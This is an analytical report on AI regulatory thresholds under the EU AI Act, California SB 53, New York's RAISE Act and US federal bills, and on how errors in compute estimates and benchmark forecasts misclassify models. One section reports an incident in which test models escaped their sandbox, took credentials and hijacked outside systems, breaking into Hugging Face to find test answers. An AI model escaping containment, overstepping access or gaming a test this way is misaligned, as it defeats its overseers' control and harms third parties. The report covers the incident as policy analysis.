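# How sensitive regulatory capability thresholds are to errors in benchmark extrapolation

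## Which rules use thresholds, and where does a forecast enter them?

Some laws on artificial intelligence place extra duties on only the most powerful models. These laws usually use a numerical threshold to define which models count as powerful.

Most of these laws apply the threshold to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word in the training data). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

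A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal rules apply. The European Union sets one at 10^25 FLOP, and the model in the example falls just short of it. If the model were trained on 17 trillion tokens, it would exceed the threshold, though hardly any user could tell the two versions apart.

The alternative is a capability threshold, a level of ability, judged by tests, above which extra safeguards become mandatory. A developer might decide, for instance, that once a model can guide a biology student through making a dangerous virus, it will release the model only with stronger filters and tighter security. Part of the evidence for such a judgment comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 500 programming problems where the score is the percentage solved. A benchmark score can misstate the model's actual capability.

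Both rest on the idea of a risk threshold, the most expected harm that society will accept, such as a one-in-a-million chance per year of an AI-assisted attack that kills fifty people. No law discussed here sets a limit that precise, though California's comes closest. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. This definition puts numbers on the severity but describes the probability only as "material". Regulators cannot measure a model's risk directly, so they use capability as a proxy for risk, and compute as a proxy for capability.

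Stand-ins produce two kinds of mistake. A false negative is a model that belongs above the threshold but falls below it, and so escapes the duties. Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one, can easily produce false negatives. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, points out in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the small model inherits much of the large one's behavior at a fraction of the cost. A false positive is a model that belongs below the threshold but ends up above it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech. Its training compute is ten times the threshold for a "general-purpose" model, but the Commission would exempt such models case by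 case.

### The legal lines in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has two layers of rules for general-purpose models. All providers must supply documentation and have a copyright policy, with some relief for open-source releases. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also assess risks, run adversarial tests, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Article 51*, as it stood in July 2026, sets out two ways a model can enter this stricter layer. Either it has "high impact capabilities", which assessors must judge with technical tools "including indicators and benchmarks", or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high impact capabilities.

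So in the EU, compute is only evidence that a model has high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains these relative to other models, as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

A developer can try to rebut the presumption. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition and may include arguments that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. If it accepts them, the duties end when the developer is notified. The Commission can also designate a model that never reached 10^25 FLOP, using the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. One criterion is benchmarks and evaluations,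 and another is the number of registered users.

The Commission's guidelines add two more thresholds. A model indicatively counts as general-purpose at 10^23 FLOP of training compute, about what it takes to train a billion-parameter model on a lot of data. A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other.

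The American thresholds are all 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's main threshold. That number comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. California then wrote it into SB 53, and the other states copied California. SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Developers above the threshold must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish and follow a safety framework.

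Governor Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The original set a $100 million minimum for compute costs and explicitly covered distilled models. The amendments removed both, as the Center for Data Innovation notes, so no provision now specifically covers distilled models, the standard example of a capable model that a compute threshold misses. The amended act uses California's compute and revenue thresholds but adds an exemption for academic research that California lacks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence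 Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, from the insurance publisher IRMI.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. It takes effect on the same day as New York's act, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the framework and audit duties for large developers don't apply until 2028.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP but excludes developers with revenue of $50 million or less. Its frontier provisions became a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which went to House committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). That bill drops the revenue exclusion and sorts developers into tiers by revenue and AI spending. A developer needs both to move up, so a laboratory that spends billions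 on training but sells nothing would stay in the lowest tier. The bill would also displace state rules of this kind. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Line | Who bears the heavier duties | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | In force; fines possible since August 2, 2026 | Above 10^25 FLOP, a presumption open to rebuttal | Providers of models with systemic risk | European Commission |
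| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | In force | No single number; seven criteria for designation, one of them benchmarks and evaluations | Providers of models that the Commission designates | Mishcon de Reya |
| Commission guidelines | Published July 2025, not binding | 10^23 FLOP for a general-purpose model; one third of the original compute for a modification | Companies whose modifications pass one third | European Commission, Freshfields |
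| California SB 53 | In force | Above 10^26 FLOP | Developers with revenue above $500 million | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Starts January 1, 2027 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Morrison Foerster, IRMI |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Large developers | Davis Wright Tremaine, Center for Data Innovation |
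| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Above 10^26 FLOP and $50 million revenue | Developers with revenue above $500 million | U.S. House of Representatives |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, sent to committee in July 2026 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Over 36 months: above $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending; a further tier above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | U.S. House of Representatives |

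### No law turns on a test score alone

In the EU and the three states, a benchmark score alone does not put a model over the legal threshold. The state laws define a frontier model without using test scores.

The EU comes closest to a benchmark threshold. Read literally, Article 51 could cover a model of any size on the basis of benchmark results, because the condition is high impact capabilities and compute only supports a presumption that a model has them. But the article names no benchmark or score, so the only number a developer can check against is the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can supplement the benchmarks and indicators by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. In a footnote to its guidelines, it says it may also take benchmarks into account in the future, "if deemed appropriate", for the lower threshold at which a model counts as general-purpose.

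The rules all use compute thresholds. The guidelines call compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but use it because providers can estimate it fairly easily. California's statute gives fuller reasons in its instructions for reviewing the definitions. Reviewers must consider whether developers could tell before training that the law will cover them, how complicated the determination is, and whether outsiders could verify it. A benchmark score does badly on the first criterion because it doesn't exist until there is a model to test, so anyone who wants to use it earlier has to predict it.

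### The lines that developers draw for themselves

Test-based thresholds appear mostly in documents that developers write, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In these documents, the company generally names a dangerous ability, often in biology or hacking, and commits to particular safeguards once a model has it.

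These began as voluntary promises, but SB 53 has made them compulsory for large developers in California. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law), a large developer must describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but the section doesn't specify which ability, test or score to use. The developer must then comply with its own document or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law).

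This gives the state something to enforce, but a developer can change a threshold it finds inconvenient if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A developer therefore doesn't break that rule if it honestly predicts, on decent evidence, that its model will stay below a capability threshold and turns out to be wrong. It's hard to see how else to write the law when these predictions are so uncertain, but it means the public bears most of the harm from honest forecasting errors.

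The EU takes a less direct route. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, and they can demonstrate compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or by other means the Commission finds adequate. The FRONTIER Act would go further than California. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and very large developers would have to retain a licensed outside body to assess whether their safeguards are sufficient.

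### Three places where a forecast enters

Legislators who set a compute threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations are predicting which models will reach it years later, and that those models will be the ones worth worrying about. The EU's legislators acknowledged this in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, where the European Commission's *Recital 111* states that thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk.

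When the Biden administration chose 10^26 FLOP, no model on the market had reached it. According to the Center for Data Innovation, Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025, and the threshold is now on course to cover far more models than the handful the administration had in mind. The article finds no strong technical basis for any of these definitions. The tenfold gap between the EU and US thresholds is consistent with that finding. Both are meant to identify the most advanced models, yet a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be one under EU law but not under California law.

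The past models that drafters look at can greatly affect where they set a threshold, as happened with the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The Commission first proposed a different figure, and its reference examples included several models below 10^23 FLOP. It changed the figure after noticing that academic groups and nonprofits had trained those models purely for research, which it judged made them unrepresentative.

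Legislators know their thresholds may be wrong, so the rules include ways to revise them. The Commission must amend its thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. However, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged an update and the Commission hadn't committed to one. The July text still has 10^25. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* describes a yearly review, with the first due by January 1, 2027. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact.

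The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. That restriction makes sense if the only possible problem is a threshold that has become so low that it covers many ordinary models. But the same section requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which can make the threshold too high. If developers learn to get the same ability from a third of the compute, a model that used to need 2 × 10^26 FLOP would need only about 7 × 10^25. The law would no longer cover it, and no regulation under the bill could lower the threshold to cover it again.

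Some rules can take effect based on a developer's prediction. The EU's two-week period starts when a model meets the condition or when "it becomes known that it will be met", which can be before training finishes or even begins. The legislators' reasoning, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, is that training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the compute up front. SB 53 likewise covers a person who has started training a model and "intends to use" more than 10^26 operations.

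This forecast is easier than most because a developer knows its own compute budget, but plans can change, and later training also counts toward the total. Suppose a company plans a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the California threshold. After release, it uses another 3 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning because the method is working well. The total is now 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so the model counts as a frontier model even though the company hadn't planned to build one.

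Companies that modify other people's models have a harder task, because they must estimate the original model's training compute, which its developer may keep secret. If the original model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the one-third threshold is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that can't estimate the original compute must instead use a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which in this example is a sixth of the threshold it would otherwise face.

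The rebuttal procedure can require an even harder forecast. A developer presents its arguments together with its notification, which may be due before the model is finished. To argue at that point that the model won't match the most advanced ones, the developer has to predict both what its own model will be able to do and what "most advanced" will mean when the model is finished. A compute budget doesn't settle either question, so the developer needs benchmark extrapolation, which is predicting a future model's score from the scores, dates or training compute of earlier models.

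**The evaluator's inference.** Thorough testing for dangerous capabilities is slow and needs scarce experts, so evaluators are tempted to predict a new model's results from the last model's. Suppose a company's previous model scored 40% on a set of virology problems, and the company requires full testing at 60%. The new model used twice the compute, and past doublings have added about six points each. An evaluator who trusts the trend expects 46% and runs only a short set of checks. If this doubling added 25 points instead, the model would be above the threshold at 65% but would not have been fully tested.

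The laws leave a good deal of room for this kind of reasoning. Under SB 53 it is the developer's own framework that describes how the company decides when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary write criteria for that decision. It would also oblige large developers to describe how they use a third party to assess "the risk that such risk thresholds will be exceeded", which is a request for a forecast in so many words. (The bill's "risk thresholds" are capability thresholds in the sense used here: they serve to judge whether a model has a dangerous capability.)

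### Why the models near the line matter most

A wrong forecast matters legally only if it puts a model on the wrong side of a threshold. For example, a developer might underestimate its training compute by 30% under a rule with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If it expected 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure is about 5.7 × 10^25, and the rule still doesn't apply. If it expected 9 × 10^25, the true figure is about 1.3 × 10^26, and the developer has missed a set of legal duties. Test scores work the same way. If the capability threshold is 60%, a five-point error makes no difference for a model that scores 20% or 95%, but it can change whether a model that scores 58% meets the threshold.

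To estimate how many models the rule will misclassify, a regulator needs to know both the average size of forecasting errors and how many models are close enough to the threshold for such errors to put them on the wrong side. There may be many such models if developers aim to stay just below the threshold.

The legislator's error puts the threshold itself in the wrong place. If the models that deserve the extra duties start at 3 × 10^25 FLOP but the statute sets the threshold at 10^26, every model in between is a false negative, however carefully its developer has counted compute.

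## How reliable is training compute as a trigger?

Legislators who set a compute threshold can misjudge how much compute developers will use, or how capable a model trained with a given amount of compute will be. These errors are separate, so a threshold can cover a sensible number of models and still cover the wrong ones.

### How many models will cross the thresholds

In April 2025 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, forecast how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, and 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. The researchers used a public database of notable AI models to measure how training compute varied among the releases of 2017 to 2023. They then built scenarios for how that distribution would look in each later year up to 2028, and counted the releases above each threshold.

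GovAI gave its results as 90% prediction intervals, which are ranges that should contain the true number nine times out of ten. By the end of 2028 it expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26. The top of each range is about three times the bottom, so a regulator couldn't use it to decide how many reviewers to hire. (The number was much steadier for a relative threshold, one that moves with the largest training run of the day.)

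*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, builds its projection from six inputs. Three of them determine the size of the largest training run each year: spending on the computing cluster, computation per dollar, and the length of the run. In the median scenario, spending grows about threefold a year, computation per dollar 1.3-fold, and run length 1.13-fold. Their product is about 4.4, close to the 4.6-fold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch assumes.

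The other inputs determine how far the rest of the year's models fall below that largest run. Epoch starts with the distribution of training compute across models from 2010 to 2024, with each model's compute expressed as a fraction of the largest run. It adjusts this distribution to match an assumed number of models that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. It then assumes a total number of notable models for the year, draws that many from the distribution, and counts how many exceed the threshold. Epoch ran this for a median scenario and two it considers plausible extremes.

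| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | By the start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

Epoch published these figures in May 2025, so the extremes for early 2027 differ eightfold in a forecast less than two years ahead. Most of the near-term uncertainty comes from one input, the number of models near the largest run in training compute. Only the largest runs had reached the threshold, so the count depends on how many other laboratories can afford runs of that size. Epoch expects 10^26 FLOP to be an average amount of compute for a notable model by 2030, when the total number of models matters more.

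The scenarios also depend heavily on judgment. Epoch first put the cost of the largest cluster at about $300 billion in the median scenario and $2 trillion in the aggressive one, then lowered both figures after calculating how much electricity all the projected training would need. It checked its assumptions about investment and about models near the frontier against the guesses of 13 of its staff. It reports that the method did fairly well when tested on past data, even five years ahead, though the underlying trends held steady in those years.

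The two forecasts roughly agree. Epoch's median forecast is 80 models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2028 and 235 two years later, which implies about 140 to 160 at the start of 2029. The upper bound of GovAI's interval for almost the same date is 148. But both forecasts extrapolate from the same database, so if its data on past models are misleading, both will be wrong in the same direction.

Neither forecast has reached its target date, and there is little data to check them against so far. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, contains 33 models. Only two have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26). To fall within GovAI's interval, the number of models above 10^25 would have to grow by between 38% and 89% a year until the end of 2028, and the number above 10^26 would have to multiply by between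 2.4 and 3.4 every year. Epoch's median of 30 models above 10^26 by January 2027 would require even faster growth, a fifteenfold rise in eighteen months. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, wrote in October 2025 that outside analysts still put only a few models above 10^26, though it expected other major laboratories to get there soon.

A regulator's count could differ from all of these. Epoch counts training runs, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from it, as one model. An agency that counted each released version separately would get a higher number. Epoch's projection also covers only notable models, which makes little difference near the frontier but a large one at lower compute thresholds. Epoch knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, the EU's lower threshold, and considered only 156 of them notable.

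### Estimating compute that developers keep secret

Developers know how much compute they used, but most of the leading ones don't publish it. Outsiders have to estimate the figure, and the accuracy of their estimates depends on what the developer has revealed.

Estimates of training compute are most reliable when a model's parameter count and number of training tokens are public, because six times their product is a decent approximation. Epoch used this method to estimate that Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

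If only the hardware is known, outsiders estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and the length of the run. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, does this for Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models. It assumes 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of 2 × 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% utilization for three months. That gives about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, thirteen times the American threshold.

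Every factor in the product is a guess. An H100 is about half as fast if the developer trains with 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, and Epoch allows for utilization between 20% and 60%. Together, these two factors make the highest estimate six times the lowest, not counting uncertainty about how many chips there were or how long they ran.

When even the hardware is secret, Epoch estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then reads off the compute that matches the model's score on each curve and takes the median. Epoch tested this method by hiding the known compute of some models and estimating it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

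An error of that size doesn't matter for Grok-3, but it could put many other models on the wrong side of a threshold. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and if that is too low by a factor of 2.2, the true figure is 1.4 × 10^26. Of the seven test results that Epoch lists, two were false positives under the EU's threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP but was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25, and a Llama-3 model took 6.3 × 10^24 but was estimated at 2.0 × 10^25. Five of the seven estimates were too high. The sample is small, but the pattern fits a known weakness of the method. Newer models get better scores from the same compute, so a curve fitted to older models overestimates how much compute they used. Epoch declined to use the method on Gemini 2.0 Pro for that reason.

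Whether a model is counted as above the threshold sometimes depends on a single assumption. Inflection said that its model Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and 40% of that is 8.4 × 10^24, just under the EU's threshold. But Inflection had reported 10^25 FLOP for an earlier and weaker model, so Epoch assumed the new one took at least as much and put it on the list.

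Besides the 33 models on its list, Epoch names 22 that it believes are below 10^25 FLOP but can't confidently rule out. Even a count of existing models therefore has a wide range. If Epoch was right about the 33, between 33 and 55 publicly known models were above the EU's threshold in mid-2025.

Regulators are better placed than Epoch to learn a model's training compute because they can demand the figure, and a developer that lies about it takes a legal risk. Outside estimates are mainly useful for checking on developers that don't come forward. Estimating compute from benchmark scores is a strange way to do this, because the scores measure capability, which is what the law uses compute to approximate.

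### What a given amount of compute can do

Compute became a proxy for capability because a language model's pretraining loss falls predictably as developers add compute. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that loss follows a power law in compute. If the exponent is 0.05, for instance, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%.

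The regularity concerns loss, though, while legislators worry about what a model can do. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss is good for forecasting how strong a model will be when pretraining ends. But pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Kaplan notes that this is the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, which are close to the abilities that safety laws address.

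Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, through better training methods, data or model designs. Epoch earlier estimated that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years. A model with the ability that the American threshold was meant to catch would then fall well below the EU's threshold too.

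The rate is not well known. In its 2025 projection, Epoch AI gave a range of existing estimates from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. Over three years, the low estimate compounds to about 6-fold and the high one to about 150-fold.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
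| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 5.3-fold | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^23 | 1.4 years |

After three years, projections from the slowest and fastest rates differ by a factor of about 25, while the ends of GovAI's intervals differ by a factor of three over a slightly longer period. These figures aren't strictly comparable, but a legislator who predicted the number of models exactly could still be badly wrong about what those models can do.

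More recent evidence suggests that progress is fast but doesn't settle the rate. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. Prices also reflect cheaper chips, smaller models and competition between sellers, so this decline doesn't directly measure any fall in the training compute required.

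Efficiency also differs between developers at any one time. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment on algorithmic progress, compares three families of models on HellaSwag, a benchmark of common sense. Gopher, from 2021, reached the same scores as Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023, with roughly a tenth of the compute. Gopher's developers had published no trick that would explain the gap. One benchmark and three families are limited evidence, but if tenfold gaps are at all common, two laboratories could each use 10^26 FLOP and produce models with very different capabilities.

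Efficiency gains can cause false negatives or false positives, depending on the law's purpose. If the duties are meant for any model with a dangerous ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, the growing number of models that have that ability but were trained with compute below the threshold are false negatives. If the duties are meant for the most advanced models of the day, as the EU's definition implies, a fixed threshold produces false positives, because the frontier advances and more ordinary models exceed the threshold. An American threshold of 10^26 can produce both errors, missing a small, efficiently trained model with a dangerous ability while covering dozens of large models that are nowhere near the frontier.

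The saving can be much larger with distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, then uses its answers to train a 20-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. Training the small model takes about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of what the large one took. That figure excludes the compute used to train the large model, even though the small model depended on it.

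Training compute also doesn't measure how well a model is safeguarded, because that depends on how much care its developer took. The Carnegie Endowment gives the example of DeepSeek's latest models at the time, which fell under 10^26 FLOP. Tests by the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that they were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

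A model also uses compute when it answers a question, at roughly two FLOP per parameter for each token it produces. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP. If the model first produces 30,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about thirty times as much compute and will often be better. Users can also run the model hundreds of times and keep the best attempt. None of this changes the model's training compute, so its legal status stays the same however capable it becomes in use.

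This makes it hard to say what "the capability" of a model is. In *AI #172*, the AI commentator Zvi reports that the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown recommends that laboratories plot benchmark results against tokens, cost or time, or at least report the budget behind each score. Zvi goes further and argues that safety tests should keep adding compute until more of it hardly helps. The same problem led Epoch to give up on estimating the training compute of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 from their scores, because the extra compute these models use when answering may break the relationship between training compute and scores.

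### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had been overestimating how much compute the company uses. He said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that McCandlish attributes many of the recent gains to better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

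Three years after the Biden administration set the American threshold at 10^26 FLOP, one of the leading developers is advancing the frontier with less training compute than that. This is the best evidence so far that the threshold misses some of the models it was written to cover.

The disclosure is also hard to reconcile with the trend behind the forecasts. Epoch estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A 2026 model under 10^26 FLOP would have used at most 2.8 times as much, whereas growth of 4.6-fold a year would have multiplied the figure by about 21 in two years. Both can be right, because the trend describes the largest runs and McCandlish was talking about most models. But Epoch's median projection is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by January 2027, and Anthropic would have been expected to supply several of them. The disclosure also makes Epoch's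 speculative figure of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, look rather high.

There had been an earlier hint of this. After the business professor Ethan Mollick published an article about new models in 2025, Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model", according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog. The company said the model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and that future models would be much bigger.

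McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and did not say how Anthropic counts compute, for example whether it includes failed runs or the compute used to generate training data. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, reports that a follow-up clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov, who often writes about AI compute, points out that "most" does not rule out the biggest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. The estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 for Mythos may therefore be right. If it is, Anthropic's models in a single year differed more than tenfold in compute.

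Anthropic has some interest in appearing efficient, but the statement supports a policy that would put the company at some disadvantage. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, which McCandlish expects to cover more of its models than of most competitors'. He also acknowledges that disclosing the information helps those competitors.

The post by backslashN draws a more pessimistic conclusion about international agreements on AI. Several proposed agreements rely on monitoring large computing clusters, assuming that nobody can build a dangerous model without one. If frontier models need less than 10^26 FLOP, monitoring would have to cover smaller clusters, and there are many more of those.

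### The Hugging Face incident

In late July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two advanced models, with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. According to an analysis from the California Assembly, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that separated their test environment from the internet, and used it to get out. They inferred that the answers to the test might be stored on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. They then obtained credentials, took over outside computers, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

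California's frontier AI law, SB 53, was in force at the time, but the state said that the incident didn't meet its reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. McCandlish says the incident fell outside the law because the law relied solely on a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

That may be true, but McCandlish also says that Anthropic can't see other developers' training figures, so his explanation can't come from the company's own data. Another possible explanation is that SB 53 restricts which incidents count. For instance, a loss of control over a model is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury, which breaking into a website normally doesn't. A lower compute threshold would have helped if the models were under 10^26 FLOP, but if the harm was of a kind the law doesn't cover, the incident would have gone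 unreported even with a threshold of zero.

In November, California published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report recommending changes to its AI laws. The Governor of California's official summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), presents the report as a response to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. This count doesn't show how many of the models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, so it is weaker evidence against the compute threshold than it may appear.

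The recommendations would still make the threshold less important. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and expand incident reporting. An earlier group of experts gave California a reason to rely less on the threshold in June 2025, when their report argued that static thresholds are both too narrow and too broad, according to *California's new roadmap for frontier AI policy*, a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel. Under their approach, a small model that helps design malware would attract scrutiny, while a large one that only does business analytics might not.

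### Compute as a first filter

Most defenders of compute thresholds accept that compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. They argue that it is good enough for deciding which models deserve a closer look, and better for that purpose than the alternatives, because it is known early, easy to measure and hard to game.

A developer knows its planned compute before it has a model to test, though this advantage has shrunk a little as developers now do more training after release.

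Calculating training compute is also far cheaper than running a serious capability test. A small company fine-tuning an ordinary model can establish in an afternoon that the law doesn't apply to it. The strongest argument for some kind of filter is that requiring capability tests from everyone would put most of the costs on companies that pose no danger.

The third reason is weaker. A developer can get a low test score by not trying very hard, but it can lower its compute only by using less. Using less, however, has become fairly easy. Suppose a company plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and would rather avoid the American rules. If efficiency improves threefold a year, about two months of progress would let it build an equally capable model with just under 10^26 FLOP, without cheating.

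A compute filter can flag too many models, because the closer review that follows will clear the harmless ones. The EU's rebuttal procedure works this way, at least on paper. But nobody is required to review the models that the filter misses. Using compute as a filter therefore requires a threshold low enough to catch nearly every dangerous model, and someone must keep lowering it as training becomes more efficient. The alternative is a separate way to cover models below the threshold, like the Commission's power to designate a model regardless of its compute. The American state laws have no such provision.

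## How are benchmark scores extrapolated, and how wide are the error bands?

Capability thresholds don't rely on the weak relationship between compute and ability, but planning around one requires extrapolating benchmark scores. Forecasters can extend the curve of a single benchmark, use a general measure of ability as an intermediate step, combine many benchmarks into one index, or track the length of tasks that models can complete. All four methods use the same S-shaped curve at some point.

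### Fitting a curve to one benchmark

Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a straight line through them eventually gives impossible values. Forecasters use the logistic function instead:

score = σ(ax + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the variable the forecaster predicts from, usually the release date or the logarithm of training compute. The number a sets how steeply the score rises with x, b shifts the curve left or right, and e is about 2.718. The score is 50% when ax + b is zero, 12% when it is −2, and 88% when it is +2. The forecaster picks the a and b that best fit the past scores, then reads the predicted score off the curve at a later date or a larger amount of compute.

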